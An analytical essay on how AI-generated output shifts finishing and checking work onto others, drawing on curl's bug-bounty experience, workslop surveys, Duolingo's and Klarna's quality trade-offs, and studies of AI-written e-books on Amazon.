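If a team merges 100 changes a month and 5 percent of them contain a defect, its users get five new defects a month. If AI doubles the number of changes and the rate stays at 5 percent, they get ten. To keep the total at five, the rate has to fall to 2.5 percent. Shore makes the same kind of argument about maintenance.

Users may accept ten defects instead of five if the changes also bring twice as many useful features. The people who repair the defects are still worse off, because their work has doubled.

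When reviewers have less time for each change, the number of defects that reach users can grow faster than the number of changes. Suppose a set of changes contains five defects and reviewers with enough time catch 60 percent of them, so two reach users. If the number of changes doubles but review hours stay the same, each change gets half as much attention, and reviewers might catch only 40 percent of the ten defects. Six would then reach users, three times as many as before, although the code is no worse.

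Measured by bugs per pull request, the 2025 figures from Faros look better than Faros presented them. Bugs per developer rose by 9 percent while merged pull requests rose by 98 percent, so bugs per pull request fell to about 55 percent of their earlier level (1.09/1.98). Faros called the code "buggier", which would be true only if the extra bugs had yet to turn up. In the 2026 report, bugs per pull request rose by 29 percent, but pull requests were 51 percent larger, so bugs per changed line still fell by about 15 percent. Wordier code may explain part of that fall.

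The incident figures are hard to reconcile, so it is easier to believe that incidents rose than that they rose by a particular amount. If each pull request were 3.4 times as likely to cause an incident, and developers merged 16 percent more of them, the number of incidents should have roughly quadrupled, but Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by 58 percent. The 3.4 and 58 percent figures can both be right only if they come from different sets of teams, or if the teams with incident records merged less than half as many pull requests as before.

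### Which teams gain

DORA, Google's research programme on how teams build and release software, asked nearly 5,000 developers about AI for its 2025 report. According to Faros's summary, AI acts as an amplifier, improving organisations that already worked well and making badly run ones worse. Over 80 percent of the developers reported productivity gains, and those who used more AI did not report more burnout.

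Several of the seven conditions that DORA lists as helpful make checking easier, such as a good system for undoing a faulty change and the habit of working in small steps. A reviewer can understand a change of 50 lines, and a team can reverse it without losing anything else. Faros found that AI led to larger changes, so a team that wants small steps has to split up what the AI writes.

Faros disputes that good habits protect a team. In its 2026 data, bugs and incidents rose as much at companies with strong engineering before AI as at the rest. Faros says surveys disagree because they record how developers feel, while its own data record what happened. Faros sells such data, so it has an interest in this explanation, although METR's first trial did show that developers can be very wrong about their own speed. Neither Faros's data nor the surveys compare similar teams with and without AI, so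 the evidence is weak both for and against the claim that well-run teams gain more.

### Tests and AI reviewers

Teams can save reviewers' time by having automated checks reject the worst changes first. The project behind curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, runs about 200 automated jobs on every pull request, and nobody looks at one until it passes. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, credited these checks with keeping poor AI-made pull requests from becoming the problem they were for other projects.

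Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) describes a steep rise in pull requests made partly with AI, not all of them good. Many contributors pasted in long AI explanations, and he suspected that some did not understand their own change. The maintainers in METR's study turned down many AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Tests check only the cases somebody thought of, and they can't show whether a change belongs in the program.

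The curl team then limited each person to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This works like the limit on sales in the 1,200-hour example, because a contributor who can't open a third pull request has a reason to finish the first two. The rule is too new to have produced results.

Another remedy is to have a second AI review the change in a fresh session, which contains the change but not the conversation that produced it. An agent that misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its own work, while a fresh session has a better chance of noticing it. The tools that review curl's pull requests, from GitHub Copilot and Augment Code, work separately from whatever tool wrote the code. Stenberg finds that after human reviewers have run out of objections to a complicated change, these tools often find one or two more, most of them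 worth fixing. He still thinks the tools can't replace people, who notice other things, such as a change that doesn't fit the design.

This is an experienced maintainer's judgement, not backed by counts of what each kind of reviewer caught. In the Faros data, an AI agent already reviewed a quarter of all pull requests and the queues still grew, though nobody knows how long they would have been without it.

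### Workslop and slop grenades

In offices, the reviewer is often a colleague who did not expect to review anything. Researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and at Stanford University coined the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 percent had received workslop in the past month. On average, respondents estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that 40 percent of workslop passed between colleagues of equal rank, 18 percent went up to managers and 16 percent came down from them.

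Each case took just under two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

These figures cover only the receiver's time. BetterUp also reports that dealing with a case took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If a case takes an hour and 51 minutes, the sender avoided about an hour and a half of work, so the company lost 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent on the AI. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the $186 cost to about $34. The loss is larger when nobody needed the work, as when AI pads a two-line message to two pages.

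These findings rest on the respondents' own estimates, as Gizmodo noted, and the cost estimate is based on their salaries. Respondents had to judge whether AI had made a document, how long they spent on it, and how long somebody else would have needed. The definition covers only bad AI work, so the survey did not measure how much good AI work people received, or how much bad work their colleagues sent before AI. The 53 percent who said they sent workslop themselves, at least some of the time, may be a more solid figure because they were admitting something against their own interest.

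The shares were nearly the same in a follow-up this year with 962 workers. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* that 38 percent had received workslop and 52.7 percent had sent it. Receivers spent an average of 3.4 hours a month revising it. The article calls this an increase from two hours the year before, but the two hours were per case, so anyone who received two cases a month in 2025 already spent almost four hours on them. The two surveys therefore don't show that the problem has grown, even though many more people now use AI at work.

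Osmonbekov reports that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, complained on a podcast in September that employees were sending each other emails and code they had not read. "We call those 'slop grenades'", he said. The colleagues who receive them have to work out what is wrong. A year earlier, Lütke had told staff that using AI was a baseline expectation and that they had to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more resources.

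The two statements are compatible, since he wants people to use AI and to read what it produces. But a manager can see much more easily whether people use AI than whether they read the result. In the 2026 survey, workslop was more common where the organisation encouraged AI use. This does not prove that encouragement makes people careless, because more AI use of any kind would produce the same pattern.

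Offices have no equivalent of curl's 200 automated jobs, and the main check on people who send workslop is their reputation. Recipients thought colleagues who sent it were less competent and friendly, and 36 percent wanted to avoid working with them again. Even so, more than half of the workers admit to sending it. Some companies instead pay outsiders to do the finishing, so whoever ordered the draft pays for it. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, points to rising demand on freelance marketplaces for people to clean up AI output.

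### The end of curl's bug bounty

Unlike colleagues, volunteers who run an open-source project can't complain to the sender's manager about work they receive from strangers. The curl project has documented its experience with such work in unusual detail.

In April 2019, curl began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. It did this through HackerOne, a website that connects companies with people who look for such flaws. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, and Stenberg considered it a success. But the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025.

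Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports to curl were AI slop. One report shown in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), attributed the problem to a function that did not exist and included an invented record of a crash. Three or four members of the security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, so one report took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. At a success rate of 5 percent, the team had to read 20 reports to find each real vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 person-hours. At 15 percent, it would have taken 10 to 80. Some of the team had only three hours a week for curl.

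The reporter needed only a few minutes and had a chance of a reward. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but they can open a new account. The people who read the report had to do the finishing, which meant checking whether it was true.

The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg gave two reasons besides AI slop. Reports that did not look like AI had also got worse, though he suspected AI was behind many of them, and reporters increasingly argued that their finding was critical without helping to fix it. He also reported that other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no similar rise in reports, and he could not fully explain why curl had.

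Stenberg decided against charging people to submit reports, though many had suggested it. A fee refunded for good reports would work like a seller's guarantee, because senders would lose their money on bad ones. But he expected trouble with international payments and disputes, and thought a fee would put off some people with real findings.

### Better reports, more work

Within weeks the reports changed. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the slop had stopped being a problem and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16 percent. Almost everyone was now using AI to find flaws, and its findings were usually correct. In October, in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he objected to people still calling such reports slop, since most are accurate, though far too long.

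Stenberg attributes the improvement to better tools, although the bounty ended just before it. When somebody asked what curl had changed, he replied from his account bagder that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That overlooks the end of the rewards, which may have driven away some of the worst reporters. But the number of reports went up, and removing the money would not be expected to cause that. Maintainers of other projects, among them glibc, Vim and Node.js, supported his account of the new reports in a discussion that Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* describes. Better tools explain a change in many projects more easily than one project's decision does.

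In mid-2025 curl received about two reports a week. In late May, Stenberg wrote in a post excerpted by Willison that more than one was arriving every day, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. A fabricated report needs no more work once someone recognises it as fabricated, but for a correct one the team must decide how serious the flaw is, find out when it entered the code, write a patch, and publish an advisory for users. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days, and the reports rarely contain fixes.

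Better AI output has made finding flaws quick, but judging whether they matter is still slow, and that work falls to different people. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a vendor of security tools, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

A scan in November shows what the judging involves. The project had signed up for a free service from Anthropic that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, and on November 5 it received 45 of them in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

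| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report suggested a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Users had never run into most of the other 41 real problems. Some came with a patch that was almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the long report and write the fix.

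Bug reporters can also do more of the finishing themselves. Engineers at Aisle, a security company, spent about a year examining curl with AI tools. They found 35 vulnerabilities that were later published, more than any other group or person has found, and wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports only positive experiences with them. Aisle used the same kind of technology as the people who flooded the project with reports, but its skilled staff checked the findings before sending them. Users gained from the other reports too, since each valid one led to a fix in software on billions of devices, though users don't pay for the hours this took.

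### Closing the door for a month

In July the curl team refused all vulnerability reports. Maintainers went on holiday or returned to features and documentation they had neglected. No emergency came up, and no worried company bought a support contract, though Stenberg had promised to keep helping paying customers (*What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg, 2026). He expected a month's worth of reports to arrive at once when the team started accepting them again. Seven came in the first week, and one of them was a confirmed vulnerability, according to his newsletter of August 8, 2026.

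The pause gave the team a rest, but the volume came back, with about ten reports per day in one week in October. The team then decided to handle all reports of low or medium severity in public from October 26, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Serious flaws stay private because attackers can also read public reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that each report takes as much effort as before, and hopes only that more people will share the work.

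The curl project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which cuts the work per report. An ordinary bug needs no advisory, and the companies that use curl don't have to react to it. The team can't be too strict, because other organisations can list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue if curl refuses to. Somebody also still has to fix the bugs, and eleven of them were unfixed thirteen days after Anthropic's email.

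## Duolingo and Klarna: two companies that named the trade-off

Company executives can decide how much finishing to pay for, unlike the curl team, which received unfinished work from people it could not manage. Executives seldom admit in public that they accept lower quality in return for speed or savings, but two did in the spring of 2025. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, told his staff that quality might sometimes suffer, and Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, said that quality there had already suffered.

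### Duolingo's "small hits on quality"

On April 28, 2025, von Ahn emailed all employees that Duolingo was going to be "AI-first", and then posted the email on LinkedIn (Braun, 2025, *Duolingo's CEO outlined his plan to become an 'AI-first' company*). He wrote that the company could not wait for the technology to be perfect, and that he preferred "occasional small hits on quality" to being too slow, a passage Merritt quoted in Fortune at the time. Business Ghana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI* contains the full text. Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews, and give a team more people only if it could not automate more of its work.

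Von Ahn's main reason was that teaching a language requires a lot of material, and he did not mention saving money. He wrote that without AI it would take decades to bring Duolingo's content to more learners, and that the company owed it to them to do so as soon as possible.

He also didn't say which products might get worse, or how large a "small" hit could be. The memo shows that he was willing to accept some loss of quality, but it doesn't show whether the courses got worse. He was more optimistic two days later, when a press release quoted him praising "unprecedented speed and quality". In May he described AI as a way to speed up work "at the same or better level of quality" (Erin Davis, 2025, *‘Continuing to Hire’: Duolingo’s CEO Clarifies AI Stance After Backlash*). He offered no measurements with any of these statements.

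### 148 courses from a shared template

Duolingo (2025) announced 148 new courses, which it had made in less than a year. Its first 100 had taken about 12 years, so the number of courses it made per year rose about 18-fold.

The amount of new teaching material rose much less than the number of courses. Each of the 148 courses teaches one of seven languages, such as Spanish, Japanese or Korean. Duolingo counts Japanese for Thai speakers and Japanese for Spanish speakers as two courses, and it now offers all seven to speakers of 28 languages. Staff build one good base course and adapt it for each group of speakers, a method Duolingo calls shared content. Reusing a base course would have saved work even with human translators, and Duolingo did not separate that saving from AI's contribution.

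The template also gives a company good reason to polish the base course and check each adaptation lightly. An hour spent improving the base Japanese course helps speakers of more than two dozen languages, while an hour checking the Thai version helps only Thai speakers.

Light checking could miss some problems. In an undated blog post about how it makes courses, Duolingo gives the example of the Spanish verb *gustar*. Spanish speakers say that something is pleasing to them where English speakers say they like it, so designers of a course for English speakers introduce the verb late and give it plenty of lessons. Italian has a similar construction, so Italian speakers need much less help. A shared course treats both groups alike unless somebody adapts that part.

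The post divides the work into four stages, with less human work at each one:

1. Curriculum designers decide what to teach and in what order.
2. Content developers write sentences and dialogues, with AI suggesting translations.
3. Software turns most of this material into exercises, though people write the questions about longer texts.
4. Software chooses which exercises each learner sees.

By August 2025, AI had taken over much of the second stage in some courses. In *How we used AI to speed up content production by 5X*, Cheong (2025) reports that writing the sentences by hand had taken around 600 hours per course. If the fivefold speedup in the title applies to all of those hours, about 120 remain.

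Neowin's *Duolingo's AI content push backfires; an entire course loses key words* describes the new process, in which one AI system writes candidate sentences from a teaching plan and others label each sentence for qualities such as correct grammar and sense. The system then selects the best. Duolingo's engineers found that AI was better at checking its output than at producing it, which counts against the assumption that finishing work stays slow. They still needed examples chosen by people to steer the system.

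Duolingo's system once produced an entire French course without the French words for "and" or "or". A sentence can be good without either word, so checking sentences one at a time would not catch the omission, and somebody had to look at the whole course. The company has since fixed the problem, and Neowin does not report whether any learner saw the faulty version.

The 148 courses were also short. Most of their content covered A1 and A2, the two lowest of the six levels on the European language scale, and Duolingo promised more advanced material in the coming months. In the company's February 2026 letter to shareholders (*Form 8-K/A*, 2026), von Ahn still listed advanced content as something to invest in. He wanted every course in the nine most popular languages to reach B2, the fourth level, which he considers enough for an office job.

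Duolingo thus made many beginner courses first and left the harder levels for later, much as the last-20-percent argument predicts. But a beginner course can still teach its material well. Many speakers of Thai, Tamil and other Asian languages could previously learn only English on the app, so even a short Korean course gave them an option they didn't have before.

### Slower growth, then faster growth

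Willison (2025) noticed a backlash against the memo, particularly on TikTok, but had trouble telling whether it threatened the business or came from a loud minority. Von Ahn's replies were mainly about jobs. In August 2025 he said that the memo "did not give enough context" and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'*). His reply did not address the worry about contractors, whose work the memo had proposed to hand to AI.

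Duolingo's daily users kept rising, but growth slowed until this year. The table combines figures from the company's letters, Pulse 2.0, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), and Sanders's *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026).

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 37.2 million | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | 40.5 million | 51% |
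| July–September 2025 | 50.5 million | 36% |
| October–December 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% |
| April–June 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% |
| July–September 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% |

Growth was already slowing before the memo, as usually happens when a company gets larger. In Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q3 2025* (2025), von Ahn blamed the slowdown partly on a decision to post less "unhinged" content on social media after feedback from the company's community. In February 2026 he added that Duolingo had shown free users too many advertisements and prompts to subscribe. He did not blame the quality of the courses, though a chief executive would be unlikely to volunteer such a problem to shareholders.

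The February letter describes a second trade-off, this time with a dollar figure. Duolingo would make the free version less irritating and give up more than $50 million in bookings, the money that customers commit in a given period. Von Ahn expected bookings to grow by about 11 percent in 2026 instead of nearly 20 percent. A firm with one main product has a reason to improve it, since it can't simply move on to the next one. But Duolingo gave up the money mostly to remove annoyances, which is different from finishing the courses.

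By the autumn of 2026 user growth had picked up again, but revenue growth had slowed to 13.7 percent, from 41 percent a year earlier. Von Ahn credited most of the new users to improvements found through A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions of a feature. Duolingo runs hundreds of these tests a week, and in the most recent month it ran about 90 percent more than a year earlier, with about 10 percent more employees. Testing more versions may help quality here, because the company can discard those that fail.

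Several other things also brought users in. In one campaign, learners could restore their longest run of consecutive days on the app by completing three lessons. According to Pulse 2.0, 15.4 million people did so, and nearly 8 million of them had no active run when the campaign began. Duolingo also ran promotions with two video games and spent more than $60 million on paid marketing, by its own rough figures. Its chess course has reached 10 million daily users, so some of the growth may not come from language learning. The totals therefore can't show whether the 148 courses are good.

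The share price is also a poor guide. It fell from $321.84 at the end of September 2025 to $175.50 at the end of December. Between those dates, von Ahn told shareholders that Duolingo would invest more in teaching and put user growth ahead of revenue. That announcement may have contributed to the fall, even though the change might improve the product.

Duolingo's A/B tests mainly improved retention, which measures whether people come back, not how much they learn. In *Is Duolingo’s AI-First Course Expansion the Future of EdTech*, Michael Trucano, an education specialist at the Brookings Institution, warns that optimising for engagement instead of learning can be harmful. An exercise that flatters the learner might raise retention while teaching very little.

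Nobody appears to have published an independent test of what people learn from the new courses. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to an AI-made course or an older one in the same language, then give both groups the same speaking and reading exam after equal hours of study. Duolingo has enough users to run such a trial.

Duolingo does have one clear example of cheaper AI giving more people a feature it considers important for learning. In Video Call, learners practise conversation with an AI character. A call once cost the company about 30 cents and now costs well under one cent, mainly because it switched to models whose weights anyone can download. Duolingo has moved the feature from its most expensive subscription to a cheaper one with about ten times as many subscribers.

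### Klarna's customer service

Klarna lets shoppers pay for purchases later. Its case concerns customer service, not software or content, so it's relevant here only as an example of a company that retreated after putting cost ahead of quality.

Klarna was one of the first companies to work with OpenAI, and Siemiatkowski said in 2023 that he wanted it to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna stopped hiring late in 2023, and in 2024 it announced that its AI agent was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Gizmodo reported Klarna's claim that the agent handled two-thirds of customer conversations within its first month. A February 2025 article in Fortune reported the company's claim that the agent resolved cases nine minutes faster than people did.

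All of these figures measure throughput, not customer satisfaction. The fall in staff numbers is also weak evidence that AI replaced people. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had shrunk from about 4,500 employees to 3,500 because about 20 percent left each year and the company did not replace them. One year of such departures would leave about 3,600 employees, whether or not AI could do the work of those who left.

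In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Three months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), he had told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that people do.

A company could easily make this mistake. Suppose an AI agent saves $3 per conversation and each customer is worth $150 a year. The saving disappears if one extra customer in every 50 leaves because of a bad answer. Managers can see the $3 on the next monthly bill, but the customer may leave half a year later without giving a reason. Siemiatkowski did not publish figures like these or any measure of how far quality had fallen.

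His admission is more credible than the earlier boasts because it made his own strategy look bad. But it also helped advertise the new strategy, in which customers could always reach a person if they wanted to, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported. Klarna began a pilot for the new work with an "Uber type of setup", as quoted in Fisher (2025), *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*.

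The reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and that the exception was freelance customer service agents for its outsourcing division. Later that month, Siemiatkowski clarified that he was not giving up on AI in customer service (Floyd March, 2025, *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). In June he told an audience in London that "two things can be true at the same time". Klarna planned to keep its AI agents and offer contact with a person as a premium service (Dominic-Madori Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*). These statements are about a year and a half old, and Klarna may have changed its approach again as the models improved.

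Customer service is easier to repair than software. Each conversation is separate, so earlier bad answers don't hold back a better agent, although some customers may not return. A software team that hires more people still has to maintain the code it has already written. Duolingo falls between them, since correcting an error in a base course can improve every version that shares it, but someone has to find the error first.

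### Companies that never announced a trade-off

Von Ahn and Siemiatkowski attracted attention because they talked so openly about AI. A company that quietly replaced half of its support staff and then received more complaints could just as quietly hire people again. Another might have lowered quality without its customers noticing, and would have no reason to tell them.

Press reports therefore can't show how often companies give up quality for speed, or how often they regret it. They also leave out companies that used AI to work faster and kept their standards, because those cases are less newsworthy.

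## Books on Amazon

Duolingo and Klarna each have one brand to protect, but self-published novelists can bring out another book under another name at almost no cost, so they are closer to the producer in the 1,200-hour example. Amazon's Kindle platform has let people sell e-books without a publisher's approval since 2008, and Amazon now sells about two thirds of the world's e-books. Each book's page shows how many readers have rated it, so outsiders can compare millions of books, including those with no news coverage.

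### More draws, more winners

More books can mean more good books even if the average book gets worse, because nobody knows in advance which ones readers will like. Many self-published books, for example, have become best sellers.

*Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, by Aguiar and Waldfogel, applies this argument to recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008. If record labels could predict how popular each album would be, the extra albums would be ones they had rightly rejected, and listeners would gain little. They can't, so some of the extra albums become hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the tripling is therefore worth perhaps more than ten times as much to listeners as it would be if labels could predict popularity. Lower costs allow producers to "take more draws", they write in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's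 *The long tail is better than you think* (2016).

Cheaper recording and distribution did not directly change the quality of music, but AI directly affects the quality of books. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) accounts for this with a simple model in which book quality follows a bell curve. If 1,000 books come out in a month, the 100th-best is better than 90 percent of them. If 2,000 come out and quality follows the same curve, the 100th-best is better than 95 percent of them, so it is a better book than before. A drop in average quality can cancel this gain.

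The table works this out for three places in the ranking. Quality is in standard deviations above the old average.

| Place in the ranking | 1,000 books | 2,000 books, same average | 2,000 books, average 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.28 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.34 |
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Doubling the number of books improves the middle of the ranking most, because very good books are rare and a second thousand adds only a few. When average quality also falls, the top of the ranking is therefore the first part to get worse. In this example, the tenth-best book is slightly worse than before, while the 500th-best is clearly better.

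In Reimers and Waldfogel's illustration, the number of books grows fivefold and average quality falls by half a standard deviation. Their figure shows the 200th-best book improving, but by their stated numbers it is slightly worse than before (3.04 against 3.09). If the number of books grows from 200,000 to a million, I calculate that quality improves only from about 700th place down.

The model also assumes that books made with AI vary as much in quality as other books do. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin compared extra books to "shots on goal", but doubted that AI books differ enough from one another to include outstanding ones.

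### Ten million e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel counted the new English-language e-books in each of Amazon's 30 categories, month by month from 2020 to 2025, and found more than ten million. They took a random sample of about 331,000 and recorded each book's sales rank, average star rating and number of ratings.

Their main stand-in for quality is the number of ratings, which reflects how many people used a book rather than how good it was. In older data, the number of ratings correlated with estimated sales at almost 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. Newer books have had less time to collect ratings, so the two economists counted ratings in February and April 2026 and used the growth to estimate how many each book would have six years after release.

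For about 48,000 of the books, they also ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They counted a book as an AI book if Pangram flagged any part of the preview. In about 95 percent of cases, Pangram classified the whole preview as either human or AI.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million |
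| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The number of books without AI text hardly changed, so AI books account for most of the growth. The release counts don't depend on Pangram, so this steady number is some evidence that Pangram's results are about right overall. Monthly figures rose more steeply than the yearly totals, from about 100,000 books a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025.

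Amazon disputed the size of the increase, saying its own records did not show so large a rise, but declined to publish them, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026). Counts of ISBNs, the codes the book trade uses to identify books, are mixed. The number of new ISBNs fell between 2023 and 2024, but Chakrabarty and Liu cite a 39 percent rise in self-published American titles with an ISBN in 2025, to more than 3.5 million. Many Kindle authors never get an ISBN, so these counts could easily miss part of the growth.

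Releases grew fastest in nonfiction. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, they rose 9-fold in travel, 7-fold in sports and outdoors, and 5-fold in self-help. Romance, where the two economists had expected the most AI, only tripled, and education and teaching did not grow.

### Fewer readers per book, more books with some readers

In the sample, books with AI text averaged 6 ratings and the others averaged 83. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the AI books were newer and the others included books from before ChatGPT. After adjusting for age and comparing books in the same category and month, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books had 61 percent fewer ratings. The AI books also had lower star ratings (4.22 out of 5, against 4.46) and cost about half as much.

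Where the number of releases in a category doubled, the typical book got about 35 percent fewer ratings. But the middle of the ranking improved. The 800th-best book of the month had more than twice as many ratings as the 800th-best book before, while the 200 most-rated books in each category and month did not improve. This is roughly what the model predicts when many weaker books join the market.

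### From "a quarter to a half" to "only modestly"

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much the extra books added to consumer surplus, the value that readers get beyond the price. Their estimate fell sharply as they revised the paper this year:

| Version | What it compares | Gain to readers |
|---|---|---|
| January | All books from 2023–25 with all books from 2020–22 | 21%, or 53% if releases triple |
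| Summary of May 1 | The same | about 5%, or about 10% if releases triple |
| May revision | All books from 2025 with only those without AI text | 7% |
| Latest version | Not stated in the abstract | "only modestly" |

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that AI could eventually raise the surplus by "a quarter to a half". They had not yet used an AI detector, so they attributed every difference between the two periods to AI. The upper figure also assumed that releases would stay at three times their old level. If the number of books had not grown, the lower average quality would have cut the surplus by 13 percent.

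Most of the drop in the estimated gain came before the comparison changed. The May 1 summary, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), covers the same two periods and the same numbers of books, but gives a gain of about 5 percent instead of 21. It does not explain the change. One possible reason is the forecast of future ratings. Many of the newer books had been on sale for only a few months, so the result depended heavily on how many ratings they were forecast to collect over the following years.

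The May revision makes a narrower estimate of how much less each year's books would be worth to readers without those containing AI text. By this measure, AI books added 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025, when they made up more than half of the year's books. The 2025 figure ranges from 3 to 10 percent, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another.

Reimers and Waldfogel's method can't show that readers lose from having more books. Their model assumes that readers ignore bad books with no effort, so a longer list is always worth at least as much as a shorter one. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, also says the gain depends on readers being able to ignore low-quality books easily. Zhang and Zhang's model of a market that splits in two instead assumes that clutter makes searching harder. Reimers and Waldfogel did not measure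 how long readers search.

The calculation also assumes that AI did not change which human-written books were published. If lower earnings eventually drive some authors to quit, readers will lose books that the estimate treats as unaffected.

The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), replaces "quality" in its title with "usage". The new word fits the measure better, because how many readers a book has doesn't always reflect how good it is.

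### Newcomers and established authors

Average ratings could have fallen because established authors now take less care, or because weaker authors have joined the market. To find out, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every e-book released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, such as US travel and alternative history, and followed individual authors. More than 40 percent of recent books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI-generated text, compared with about 10 percent of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the least successful used AI most.

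The next table shows how many fewer ratings AI books received. The last column compares AI books only with other books by the same author.

| Year | Compared with all other books | Compared with the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer | 35% fewer |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer |

Most of the gap therefore comes from who uses AI. Successful authors mostly write without it, and AI books come mainly from people whose books would have had few readers anyway. This fits the explanation that low-quality newcomers pull down the average.

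The smaller gap within one author's work fits the strict form of the last-20-percent argument more closely. A book written with AI reaches about 30 percent fewer readers than the same author's books written without it, perhaps because the author stopped working on it earlier. Authors may also save AI for their weaker ideas, or readers may avoid a book that sounds machine-made.

Established authors have released more books since 2024. In the latest version of the study, their output of books without AI text held steady, so the AI books came on top of their usual work. An author who adds two quick AI books a year to one careful novel lowers the average quality of their work without neglecting the novel.

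Some newcomers publish on a scale that no one could manage by hand. One author had 456 titles in the eight categories, with 37 reader ratings in total. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* mentions Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week. Some of them have never sold a copy, but an author loses little on an unsold book if it took an afternoon to make.

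Amazon limits authors to three new titles a day, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*. That still allows more than 1,000 books a year, so it does much less to encourage finished work than curl's limit of two open pull requests per contributor. Authors must tell Amazon if AI generated the text, but Amazon does not tell customers. Buyers have to rely on a short preview and reviews, and a new book has no reviews yet.

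### 14,419 novels and their daily sales

Reimers and Waldfogel measured what readers gain from AI books. Chakrabarty and Liu studied how such books affect other authors' earnings. They took 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. They ran the full text of each novel, rather than a preview, through Pangram and matched the novels to daily sales records through June 2026.

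| | Share of novels | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These sales cover advance orders and the first 90 days after each novel's launch. The average novel with more than 25 percent AI text earned about half as much as the average novel without any. The gap is wider for novels with more than half AI text, which make up 15 percent of the sample but only 7.1 percent of its revenue.

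The share of AI books is much lower here than the 53 percent that Reimers and Waldfogel found for 2025. Chakrabarty and Liu left out every title that never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking, which excludes most books that nobody buys. They also studied only fiction and averaged over more than three years.

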